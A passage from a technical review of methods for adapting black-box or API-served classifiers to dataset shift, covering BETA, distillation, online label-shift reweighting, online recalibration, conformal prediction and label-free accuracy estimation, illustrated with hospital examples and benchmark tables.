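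Cleaning images with a diffusion model avoids the search but needs a generator trained on source data. The generator adds noise to a target image and then removes it, which makes the image look more like a source image.

### Training a replacement from the API's answers

A customer can also use the API's answers to train a local network. DINE, by some of the SHOT researchers, sends the customer's unlabelled cases to the API and trains the network to reproduce the answers, a process known as distillation. It then fine-tunes the network on the target cases without labels. The customer now has its own weights, so it can use methods such as TENT and pays for no further queries.

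*SODA* notes that these distillation methods train on the entire unlabelled target dataset. They therefore don't suit a hospital whose patients arrive one by one. The new network also learns the API's mistakes, at least before the fine-tuning. Providers may also object, since many hide a model's raw scores partly to make copying harder.

Zhang and colleagues tested distillation alone on ImageNet-C. A small network distilled from a larger one reached 50.3% accuracy, compared with 39.5% on its own and 55.5% for the larger network. This result is weak evidence about DINE, which adds the fine-tuning and lets the customer choose a larger network.

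### BETA

Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose BETA to get gradients without the API model's weights and without sending it thousands of queries. The customer runs a small public classifier, the steering model, alongside the API. BETA learns a 16-pixel-wide coloured frame and places it over the border of every image. Both models receive the framed image, but the gradient comes only from the steering model.

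Using the steering model's gradient directly does not work. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, its cosine similarity to the API model's true gradient was about 0.0006, so a frame that makes one model confident need not affect the other. BETA instead mixes the steering model's probabilities $p_S$ with the API's probabilities $p_B$:

$$p_H = \alpha\,p_S + (1-\alpha)\,p_B$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$, and minimises the entropy of the mixture. That entropy splits into three parts:

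$$H(p_H) = \alpha H(p_S) + (1-\alpha)H(p_B) + JS_\alpha(p_S, p_B)$$

The last part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two predictions differ and is zero when they agree. BETA cannot compute how $p_B$ depends on the frame, so it treats $p_B$ as fixed, and the middle part drops out of the gradient. The remaining parts push the steering model's predictions to be confident and to match the API's.

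Suppose the steering model gives a patient an 80% chance of illness and the API gives 30%. The mixture is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69. If the steering model's estimate rises to 95%, the entropy stays at about 0.69. If it falls to 20%, closer to the API's, the entropy drops to 0.57. The API's answer therefore determines which way the frame develops. When the API is confident and wrong, the frame moves towards the wrong class, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

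It is less clear why such a frame should help the API model. Zhang and colleagues argue that both networks learned from similar images, so a pixel change that makes an image easier for one tends to make it easier for the other. The evidence for this is experimental.

The mixed objective is unstable on its own. BETA therefore ignores images on which the steering model is very uncertain, and penalises frames that move the steering model's prediction too far from its prediction for the plain image. It also adjusts the steering model's normalisation layers, much as TENT would. On ImageNet-C, using the mixture and frame without the first two measures lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 51.6%. With both, accuracy rose to 62.6%.

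### Results on ImageNet-C

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by adapting ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, to ImageNet-C at the highest severity. They had the model's weights but gave each method only the access it is designed for.

| Method | Access | Queries per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Black-box | 1 | 55.5% |
| TENT | White-box | – | 59.6% |
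| CoTTA | White-box | – | 61.6% |
| SAR | White-box | – | 63.6% |
| ETA (a version of EATA) | White-box | – | 65.8% |
| T3A | Grey-box | – | 56.9% |
| FOA without source statistics | Grey-box | – | 44.9% |
| LAME | Black-box | 1 | 54.1% |
| Zeroth-order search (CMA-ES) | Black-box | 16 | 54.5% |
| Zeroth-order search (random directions) | Black-box | 16 | 56.0% |
| Average over altered copies of the image | Black-box | 64 | 55.6% |
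| Diffusion | Black-box | 2 | 56.9% |
| BETA | Black-box | 1 | 62.6% |

Two white-box methods, SAR and ETA, still outperform BETA. BETA beats TENT and CoTTA on average only because each collapsed on one corruption. TENT fell from 65.7% to 2.2% on fog, and CoTTA from 32.6% to 9.6% on low contrast. TENT averages 63.7% to BETA's 62.3% when fog is excluded, and CoTTA averages 65.3% to BETA's 63.2% when low contrast is excluded. BETA's advantage over these two is therefore reliability, which matters a great deal to a hospital that cannot tell whether its model has collapsed.

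BETA is well ahead of the other black-box methods. The zeroth-order searches minimised entropy over the same kind of pixel frame as SODA but did not divide images into confident and doubtful ones as SODA does, so their results do not test SODA. The CMA-ES version improved accuracy on noise and blur but lowered it from 32.6% to 4.1% on low contrast, where it found frames that made the model confident but wrong, which the entropy objective allows. Diffusion did best on the three kinds of noise, raising accuracy from about 57% to 65%, but lowered it from 65.7% to 45.0% on fog. It took nearly 13 seconds per image, compared with 0.05 for BETA.

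TENT's gain here conflicts with a claim by Maharana and colleagues, who consider it unsuited to transformers because these use layer normalisation, which has no batch statistics to replace. TENT can still adjust layer normalisation's scale and shift, which probably explains the gain. Maharana and colleagues do report that TENT made a transformer worse on a different task, labelling every pixel of driving scenes in bad weather.

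BETA improved accuracy less when the API model was larger (from 61.1% to 65.1%) or the steering model was smaller. Using a steering model with 6 million parameters instead of 22 million reduced the gain on ViT-B/16 from 7.1 points to 2.7. With batches of only four images, accuracy was 59.3%.

### How much of the gain comes from the steering model

The steering model had an advantage that a hospital may not be able to reproduce. It could already recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it had learned from the same source population as the model behind the "API". Zhang and colleagues stress that the steering model was much weaker than the model it steered. That was true before adaptation, when its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 55.5% for the unadapted ViT-B/16. But after adaptation with SAR it reached 57.4%, which is higher than the unadapted ViT-B/16, although the paper describes it as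 well below. A customer with this steering model could therefore have adapted it and got better results than the plain API gave, without sending the API any images.

Simply averaging the two models' predictions explains only part of BETA's result. Zhang and colleagues adapted the steering model by itself, then averaged its output with the API's, and reached 57.1%.

Results with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, raise a further doubt about whether BETA's gains come from adaptation. BETA raised CLIP's accuracy from 66.7% to 77.5% on the ordinary ImageNet test set, which has no artificial corruptions. Most likely, the steering model had learned from ImageNet's labels and CLIP had not, so BETA passed on knowledge of the task. That can be useful to a customer, but it isn't adaptation to a new population. On the other four test sets in that comparison, BETA averaged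 63.7%, up from 57.2% without adaptation. A method that averages over altered copies of each image reached 64.9%, but it needed CLIP's raw scores and 448 queries per image.

Two more tests are closer to the situation of a hospital with no suitable steering model. Zhang and colleagues built a steering model from a small public version of CLIP, using only the names of the classes. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 53.3% on satellite images. On photographs of skin lesions, it rose from 55.9% to 58.6% for ordinary CLIP and from 60.9% to 62.1% for a version trained on biomedical images. The gain was smallest for the model a hospital would be most likely to use. Zhang and colleagues expect the approach to fail when CLIP cannot interpret the class names, for example when they are specialised pathology codes.

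### The cost on a commercial API

Zhang and colleagues also tested BETA on a commercial image classifier from Clarifai, at $0.0032 per query. They report that BETA gained 5.2 points on low-contrast images for $0.40, while zeroth-order search cost over $100 for a comparable result. Their claim that BETA is 250 times cheaper comes from this comparison.

The $0.40 pays for only about 120 images, so 5.2 points is about six more correct answers. The paper's appendix gives a different account of the same result, in which BETA is only as accurate as the unadapted model after about 120 images. The ratio of 250 is therefore a weak basis for a budget. The reason for the difference is still sound, because BETA learns from the query that the customer has to make anyway.

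A larger test, with a budget of $5 (about 1,560 images) for each of the 15 corruptions, gives better evidence. The method raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 54.7%, while LAME lowered it to 43.2%. Zeroth-order search was too expensive to include. The corruptions were still artificial, and the method's developers ran the test.

### What "source-free" methods take from the source

Papers generally call a method source-free if it doesn't use the training records during adaptation, but many such methods still depend on something computed from those records beforehand. Maharana and colleagues list these requirements for about 30 methods. The table combines some of their entries with entries for the black-box methods.

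| Method | What it needs from the source besides the model |
|---|---|
| SHOT, TENT, SAR | Nothing |
| EATA | A measure of each parameter's importance, computed on source data |
| FOA, DPCore, ViDA | Source statistics or a small amount of source data |
| LAME, SODA, DINE | Nothing |
| Diffusion | A generator trained on source data |
| BETA | Nothing from the developer, but a steering model that can recognise the classes |

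ETA, the most accurate method in the ImageNet-C comparison, is EATA without the importance measure, so it belongs with those that need nothing.

The difference is large for FOA. Zhang and colleagues ran it without source statistics, because an API customer would not have them, and it dropped to 44.9%, far below the score with no adaptation. The low score in their table is therefore for a reduced version of FOA. A developer could supply these statistics without releasing patient records, and a buyer could ask for them in the contract, but only a buyer that can also read the model's features could use them.

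### Prompts and in-context examples

Users can also adapt a model that accepts text by changing the wording of its prompts. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". For each image, TPT (2022) makes altered copies and adjusts the prompts to make the model's average prediction across the copies more confident. DynaPrompt (2025) also keeps prompts that worked on earlier images. Both methods need gradients. B²TPT (2025) instead searches for prompts by trial and error, with about 120 queries per image, but it inserts them as numbers inside the model, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

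Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on drawings of objects that CLIP usually meets as photographs.

| Method | Access | Sketches | Art and cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | Black-box | 46.1% | 74.0% |
| TPT | White-box | 48.0% | 77.1% |
| DynaPrompt | White-box | 48.2% | 78.2% |
| B²TPT | Grey-box | 49.5% | 78.6% |
| BETA | Black-box | 50.9% | 76.0% |

Tuning the prompt brought gains of 2 to 5 points, and greater access did not guarantee a larger one.

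A customer of a chat model can change only the prompt. The customer can describe the new population in the instructions or include solved cases from it, known as in-context examples. For instance, a hospital that uses a chat model to sort referral letters could put ten of its own letters in the prompt, each with the correct category. The weights stay the same, and the examples influence the answer only while they are in the prompt.

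These examples are target labels, which TENT and BETA do not need. Zhang and colleagues observe that work on adapting black-box models, including language models, has typically relied on labelled examples. A hospital without labels could use the model's own answers as examples, but any wrong answers would then influence later ones, much like the faulty pseudo-labels in SODA.

The hospital also needs labelled cases that are not in the prompt, to check whether the examples help. With 100 labelled letters, it could use 10 as examples and 90 for the check. If the model sorts 80% of the 90 correctly, the standard error is about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement, but not to choose reliably between two good prompts. Trying many prompts on the same 90 letters makes the best one look better than it is.

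Zhang and colleagues suggest that BETA's mixed objective could extend to language-model agents, with a small local model guiding a large remote one. They tested it only on image classification. The objective also requires $p_B$, which a chat model that returns text without probabilities would not supply.

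## Adjusting predictions as outcomes arrive (from 2021)

Most methods in the previous section adapt a model without labels, but a hospital often learns the true diagnosis later, when a laboratory result comes back or a patient returns. Online learning uses these outcomes. In each round, the learner predicts, receives the outcome and updates itself before the next.

The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best choice in hindsight. Static regret uses the best fixed choice for the whole period, while dynamic regret uses the best choice at each step. Suppose a hospital must assume each month that the disease has either its normal or its outbreak prevalence, and makes 100 mistakes in a month when it assumes correctly and 120 when it doesn't. In a year with one six-month outbreak, the hospital makes 1,320 mistakes if it keeps either assumption all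 year and 1,200 if it chooses correctly every month. If it reacts one month late to both the start and the end of the outbreak, it makes 1,240 mistakes, so its static regret is −80 and its dynamic regret is 40.

The classic algorithm is online gradient descent. After round $t$ it adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss $\ell_t$ on the latest case, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(\theta_t)$$

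Calculating the loss requires the patient's outcome, and changing $\theta$ requires the right to update the model. Since 2021, researchers have found ways to avoid one or both requirements by making the update outside the model.

### Online label shift

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, consider a stream of patients whose outcomes never arrive. Their example is a model that tells flu from hay fever, two diseases whose relative frequency changes with the season. They assume label shift, so a frozen classifier needs only new class weights. The algorithm keeps a running estimate $p$ of the class frequencies and does the following for each patient:

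1. Correct the classifier's probabilities for the class frequencies in $p$, and predict the class with the largest corrected probability.
2. Turn the classifier's original decision into a one-patient estimate $\hat q$ of the current frequencies, using the confusion matrix as in BBSE.
3. Use $\hat q$ to update $p$.

If a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a flagged patient gives an estimated prevalence of $(1-0.10)/0.70 = 129\%$ and an unflagged one gives $(0-0.10)/0.70 = -14\%$. Neither is a possible prevalence on its own, but if the classifier flags 31% of patients, the estimates average 30%, the correct prevalence.

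The simplest update, Follow The History, sets $p$ to the average of all estimates so far. It adapts slowly. After ten months at 10% and two at 30%, with equal numbers of patients each month, the average is only 13%. Averaging over only the last 100 patients would follow the outbreak, but with a standard error of about 7 points.

The other update is gradient descent on $p$. Wu and colleagues compute a loss without outcomes by taking each class's error rate on labelled reference records, using the current weights, and multiplying it by that class's share in $\hat q$.

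Both updates need calibrated probabilities, the source class frequencies and a reference set from the source population, but no training data, model weights or target labels. The table gives error rates for small photographs with artificial shifts and for computer-science preprints sorted into 23 subjects, whose frequencies changed naturally over the years.

| Method | Photographs, one lasting shift | Photographs, gradual shift | Photographs, switching every 1,000 images | Preprints |
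|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.43% | 11.63% | 11.62% | 27.21% |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight | 7.78% | 10.24% | 10.24% | 25.56% |
| Average of all history | 7.68% | 10.36% | 10.25% | 25.62% |
| Average of last 100 cases | 8.71% | 10.19% | 8.85% | 30.14% |
| Average of last 1,000 cases | 7.74% | 9.52% | 11.16% | 26.09% |
| Gradient descent | 7.78% | 9.75% | 10.21% | 25.70% |

Short windows can do very well or very badly. The 1,000-case window fails when the frequencies switch every 1,000 images, because at each switch it contains only images from the old phase. On the preprints, the 100-case window did worse than no adaptation, probably because 100 papers are too few to estimate 23 frequencies. The best online methods reduced the error on the preprints by less than 2 points.

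### Retraining or reweighting

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* criticises the theory behind this method. A fixed set of weights is a poor standard of comparison when the frequencies keep changing. The regret bound for gradient descent also assumes that the loss is convex in the weights (any local minimum is a global one), which is hard to justify because the classifier outputs a single class.

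The paper's own method updates the model's parameters using a gradient calculated on stored, labelled source records, weighted by the estimated current class frequencies. The paper proves that the average dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $(V/T)^{1/3}$, where $V$ is the sum of all absolute changes in the class frequencies. An outbreak that raises the prevalence from 10% to 30% and then ends has $V = 0.8$, because the shares of ill and healthy patients each change by 0.2 twice. If the frequencies don't change again, observing eight times as many rounds halves the bound. If they jump in every round, $V$ grows as fast as $T$ and the bound doesn't shrink.

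Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, change even more of the model. They retrain the network's feature layers on unlabelled target cases, then refit the last layer on the full training set. In their experiments, the gain over earlier methods was about as large as those methods' gain over no adaptation. One such update took 17.1 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for reweighting, so they run it only every 100 steps. Both retraining methods are for developers, since the methods require the model's weights and labelled source records throughout deployment.

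Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, obtained a bound of the same order in $V$ and $T$ with a frozen classifier. They treat estimating the class frequencies as a separate problem, and average the one-patient estimates over stretches in which the frequencies seem to change little. Their method doesn't require knowing in advance how much the frequencies will change, and it works with models that have no gradients, such as random forests.

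They tested it on photographs whose class frequencies jumped at random. The error was 16% without adaptation, 13–14% with two methods that update parameters, 11% with Follow The History and 10% with their own method. Knowing the true frequencies in every round would have reduced the error to 5.4%, so slow or noisy tracking still adds a lot of error. The comparison somewhat favours reweighting, because they deliberately kept the labelled hold-out set small, and the competing methods improved when it was larger.

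Their results also weaken Wu and colleagues' recommendation of gradient descent, because averaging the whole history gave a lower error in all 12 comparisons in the main results. These runs were much shorter than the earlier ones, at 1,000 rounds of ten cases. A customer without much data can reasonably start with the average.

Recent methods still correct a model's outputs from outside the model. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) estimates class frequencies with a streaming version of EM, and *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) applies a similar estimate to CLIP. With all these methods, as with BBSE and EM, false alarms from a new scanner would raise the estimated frequency of disease even if there were no outbreak.

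### Online recalibration

A hospital that does receive outcomes can keep recalibrating the scores as they arrive. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) takes the usual logistic recalibration, $a + b\,z$ with $z$ the log-odds of the original score, and updates $a$ and $b$ after every patient. With gradient descent, the simplest way to do this, the update is

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,(y - p'), \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(y-p')\,z$$

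where $p'$ is the corrected probability and $y$ is 1 if the patient turned out to be ill and 0 otherwise. Start from $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, with $\eta = 0.1$. If a patient with a score of 0.40 turns out to be ill, $a$ rises to 0.06 and $b$ falls to 0.976. The next patient with a score of 0.40 gets a corrected probability of 0.42.

The loss is convex in $a$ and $b$, so the standard regret bounds apply however complicated the model behind the score is. But low regret only means that the predictions do about as well as the best formula of this form, which may be badly calibrated. The paper therefore adds calibeating, a technique by Foster and Hart that corrects forecasts using the average outcome after similar past forecasts. The combined method is calibrated in the long run for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chooses. Research on online calibration is much older, and *Estimating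 Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* (2016) credits Dawid with formalising the problem and Foster and Vohra with the first techniques.

Online recalibration needs only the model's probabilities and a steady supply of outcomes.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction uses any model's outputs to give the doctor a set of possible diagnoses, rather than a corrected probability. The set contains the right diagnosis with a chosen frequency, say 90%. For the model that distinguishes healthy patients, flu and pneumonia, the cutoff for including a diagnosis comes from labelled patients outside the training data. If the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 0.30 for 90% of them, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis that reaches 0.30. A patient with probabilities of 0.45 for healthy, 0.35 for flu and 0.20 for pneumonia gets the set "healthy or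 flu".

The 90% holds if new patients are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information. Dataset shift breaks this condition. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, restore the 90% as an average over time by adjusting a single number. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the hospital accepts, here 0.10, and $\alpha_t$ the level it uses to build the set for patient $t$. After the outcome arrives, let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set missed the true diagnosis and 0 if it contained it. The update is

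$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$ and a starting level of 0.10, a miss lowers the level to $0.10 + 0.01 \times (0.10 - 1) = 0.091$, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. A hit raises the level to 0.101, which allows a smaller set. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level ends where it started only if 10% of sets miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every diagnosis, so the next outcome must be a hit and the level rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, the next outcome must be a miss, and the level falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, which limits how far the share of misses can be from $\alpha$:

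$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $91/T$. The share of misses is certain to be within about 9 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 patients, and within 1 point after 10,000. The bound holds for every kind of shift, including concept shift, because the proof makes no assumption about the data. A larger $\gamma$ tightens the bound and makes the method react faster to a shift, but it also makes set sizes less stable. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$.

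*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream. The sets may miss far too often during an outbreak and too rarely afterwards. Gibbs and Candès show that, under further assumptions, coverage is close to 90% at most times if the shift is small. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each group of patients separately. If 80% of patients are young and 20% are old, the sets can miss the correct diagnosis for 5% of the young and 30% of the old and still miss only 10% overall. The sets can even be useless, since a method that lists every diagnosis for nine patients and none for the tenth also has 90% coverage.

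Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, arranged by time zone to imitate the order in which they came in. With a fixed level, coverage dropped well below 90% when the results moved to a new time zone and, for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive sets' coverage stayed close to 90%. Gibbs and Candès displayed four of the 12 stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them. They also refitted the underlying model as new data arrived. The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on refitting, but a hospital with a frozen model should expect larger sets.

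The method requires the outcome after each prediction. If outcomes take 30 days and the hospital sees 20 patients a day, it issues about 600 more sets before a miss affects the level. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the coverage guarantees to such delays. The hospital must also follow up patients regardless of their predictions, because the bound applies only to patients whose outcomes enter the update. It can also shrink $\gamma$ over time. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), a suitable rate of decrease preserves long-run coverage and lets the threshold settle when the data are stable.

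### Audited Conformal Prediction

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, address the patients for whom the original model is least reliable. Their method uses one batch of labelled target cases instead of a continuing stream. The hospital splits the batch in two and does the following:

1. On the first part, record whether the original model's prediction was right for each patient.
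2. Train a small audit model to predict this from the patient's record and the original model's outputs.
3. On the second part, use the audit model's estimates to build and calibrate the prediction sets.

Zhou and colleagues propose two ways to do the last step. With two classes, the audit model's estimate can replace the original probability. If the original model predicts "ill" and the audit model gives this a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% ill and 30% healthy. This guarantees 90% coverage over the whole target population. The other way is to calibrate separately for patients whose predictions the audit model classifies as reliable and those whose predictions it classifies as unreliable, which guarantees 90% coverage in each group.

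The second guarantee applies to the groups as the audit model assigns them. For patients who are truly hard to classify, the guaranteed coverage falls by up to 1.1 times the share of all patients placed in the wrong group, divided by the share who are truly hard to classify. If 20% of patients are truly hard to classify and the audit model puts 2% of all patients in the wrong group, the guarantee drops from 90% to 79%.

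Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue slides, with 90% of the target images from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, every method they compared reached 90% coverage overall. Ordinary conformal prediction covered too few of the images on which the original model was unreliable. Retraining the model on the new labels produced unnecessarily large prediction sets, whether or not the original model was reliable on an image. The audited sets covered the images with unreliable predictions better and stayed about as small as the ordinary ones. However, the shift was mild, and a good audit model may be hard to train with very few labels.

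The method needs the original model's probabilities and target labels, but no training data or weights. The audit model could also use information that the original lacks. In the smoking town, a hospital that started recording smoking could train the audit model on it. The sets could then differ between a smoker and a non-smoker with otherwise identical records.

### The "black-box approach" of 2025

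*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning: A Black-Box Approach* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called AWE. The user supplies any network and any procedure for training it online, and AWE improves the result without needing to know how the procedure works. The "black box" in the title is the learning algorithm, not a model behind an API, so the method does not suit API customers.

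AWE runs several copies of the learner that started at different times, so that at least one has trained mostly on recent data. When the true labels arrive after each round, AWE trains the copies on some of them and uses the rest to measure each copy's recent accuracy. It then gives the more accurate copies more weight in the next prediction. The number of copies grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the user must still be able to train all of them.

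| Method | From the model | From the source | From the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online label shift, reweighting | Calibrated probabilities | Class frequencies; reference set | Unlabelled inputs |
| Online label shift, retraining | Weights | Labelled source records, in some versions the full training data | Unlabelled inputs |
| Online Platt scaling | Probabilities | Nothing | Outcomes as they arrive |
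| Adaptive conformal inference | Predictions or probabilities | Nothing, if earlier target outcomes are available for calibration | Outcomes as they arrive |
| Audited Conformal Prediction | Probabilities | Nothing | One batch of labelled cases |
| AWE | Ability to train the network | Nothing | Labels after every round |

A hospital with only API access could, in principle, use AWE by training its own small network that takes the API's probabilities as input. The hospital would then be adapting that network, leaving the vendor's model unchanged.

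## Estimating accuracy without labels (from 2021)

An auditor often has no outcomes from the target population, only the classifier's outputs on unlabelled cases. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several ways to estimate accuracy from these outputs, and on photographs the estimates are often within a few percentage points of the true figure. But no such method can work for every shift, and an auditor can rarely tell from the unlabelled data whether a given estimate is accurate.

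### Why unlabelled data do not determine accuracy

Suppose the disease classifier's flag is the only input feature, so that $x$ is either "flagged" or "unflagged". In the target population, the classifier flags 310 of 1,000 patients instead of 170. To calculate its error, an auditor must know how many of the 310 flagged patients and how many of the 690 unflagged patients are ill. Every row of this table fits the unlabelled data equally well.

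| What changed | Flagged, ill | Flagged, healthy | Unflagged, ill | Unflagged, healthy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 240 | 70 | 60 | 630 | 13.0% |
| Covariate shift | 146 | 164 | 17 | 673 | 18.1% |
| Concept shift, best case | 310 | 0 | 0 | 690 | 0% |
| Concept shift, worst case | 0 | 310 | 690 | 0 | 100% |

The first row keeps the source sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the second keeps the source shares of flagged and unflagged patients who are ill (47% and 2.4%). Concept shift requires neither pair to stay the same, so the error could be anything. More unlabelled patients would not help, because the auditor already knows the share of flags. More detailed records might rule out label shift, but they could not rule out concept shift.

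In a 2022 paper on unlabelled data, Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an auditor knows the source distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and the frequency $p_t(x)$ of every target record. They can then determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target data if and only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one $p_t(y \mid x)$.

If only one is possible, the auditor can calculate the error directly. For the other direction, suppose that two candidates remain, $p$ and $p'$, which give some records different chances of illness. Take a classifier that predicts "healthy" wherever $p$ gives the higher chance of illness and "ill" wherever $p$ gives the lower one. Its error under $p$ exceeds its error under $p'$ by the average of

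$$\big|\,p(\text{ill} \mid x) - p'(\text{ill} \mid x)\,\big|$$

over the target records. The same data therefore fit two different error rates. Since $p_t(y \mid x)$ is also what one needs to build the best classifier for the target, estimating the accuracy of arbitrary classifiers is as hard as finding that best classifier.

Knowing the kind of shift would tell an auditor which assumption to make, but *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the kind of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. The theorem also allows assumptions about the classifier instead of the shift, such as how its mistakes relate to its confidence. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists some of the assumptions in use, including that the class frequencies are known and that the classifier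 is calibrated on the unlabelled cases.

### Difference of confidences

If a classifier is calibrated on the target population, its average confidence there equals its accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data, so their average confidence tends to be higher than their accuracy.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the change in confidence instead. If $C_s$ and $C_t$ are the average confidences on the reference set and on the target, then

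$$\text{estimated target accuracy} = \text{source accuracy} - (C_s - C_t)$$

Suppose a classifier classifies 89% of reference patients correctly with an average confidence of 95%, so it is overconfident by 6 points. If its average confidence drops to 91% on target patients, the method assumes that it is still overconfident by 6 points and estimates its accuracy on them as 85%.

A second version relaxes this assumption by fitting a regression. The user applies artificial changes such as blur or noise to the reference images and measures how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence. A customer with a reference set can do this through an API that returns probabilities.

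Guillory and colleagues tested both versions on 12 kinds of ImageNet classifier and six natural shifts, including video frames and sketches. The simple formula's estimates were off by an average of 7.2 points, and the regression's by 5.0. Using average confidence alone gave an average error of 9.2 points, and assuming that accuracy hadn't changed gave one of 23.

The method did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. Accuracy there was 87 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet images, and the regression version's estimate was off by 39 points. The estimate was still off by 29 points when the regression was fitted to natural shifts instead of artificial ones, which requires labelled data from those natural shifts.

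A classifier calibrated on source data can still give a wrong error estimate under some kinds of shift. If the disease classifier reports calibrated source probabilities, its average confidence falls from 89% to 81.9% when the share of inputs it flags rises to 31%, so the estimated error is 18.1%. This estimate is correct under covariate shift but too high in an outbreak.

### Average Thresholded Confidence

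Garg and colleagues propose another use of confidence, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the error rate on the reference set, for example 11%.
2. Find the confidence below which 11% of reference patients fall, for example 0.70.
3. Measure the share of target patients below 0.70. If it is 16%, the estimated error is 16%.

ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even if the classifier is right about some patients below the threshold. Of 1,000 reference patients, 110 have a confidence below 0.70, and the classifier might be wrong about only 60 of them. The other 50 of its 110 mistakes are then above the threshold, and they offset the 50 correct predictions below it. ATC implicitly assumes that these two counts are also equal in the target population.

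The method needs probabilities and a reference set. It can't work on flags alone, because with only two possible scores, no threshold has 11% of patients below it.

Users can also measure confidence by the entropy of all the class probabilities. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) show in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that ATC's estimate depends only on how a score ranks the cases. With two classes, six common scores of this kind all rank cases identically, so a hospital that classifies patients as ill or healthy can use any of them. With more classes the estimates can differ, but the differences were small in tests on tweets and banking queries. They recommend using the highest class probability as the score.

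### Disagreement between two training runs

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) estimates accuracy from decisions alone, without the probabilities that the estimators above need. Jiang and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only random choices such as the order of the records. On new unlabelled images from the source population, the share on which the two networks disagreed was close to the networks' error rate.

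They attribute this to the calibration of the whole group of possible runs. Let $q_k$ be the share of runs that assign a case to class $k$. Two random runs agree on the case with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$. If the group is calibrated, the case belongs to class $k$ with probability $q_k$, so a random run is right with the same probability. Suppose 90% of runs say "healthy" and 10% say "flu". Two random runs then disagree 18% of the time. If 90% of such patients are healthy and 10% have flu, a random run is also wrong 18% of the time.

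The result is less dependable under dataset shift. Jiang and colleagues trained each network on photographs, art, cartoons or sketches and tested it on all four. With pretrained networks, disagreement was close to the error except in the shifts from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches and from sketches to photographs.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The estimate is right if the group of runs is calibrated on the target data, but checking that requires target labels. They also found that calibration got worse as the runs disagreed more, which is when a reliable estimate matters most. In their analysis, expected disagreement is the group's prediction of its own error, so it has the same weakness as average confidence.

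Jiang and colleagues describe the estimate as usable with a black-box model. It doesn't need the model's weights, but it does require training the model a second time, which an API customer can't do.

### Results on images and text

Garg and colleagues compared these estimators after adjusting each model's overall confidence on source data. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points. ATC uses the highest class probability.

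| Shift | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Toxic comments | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 17 classes of living things, same subtypes | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| 17 classes of living things, new subtypes | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
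| 26 classes of objects, new subtypes | 29.3 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

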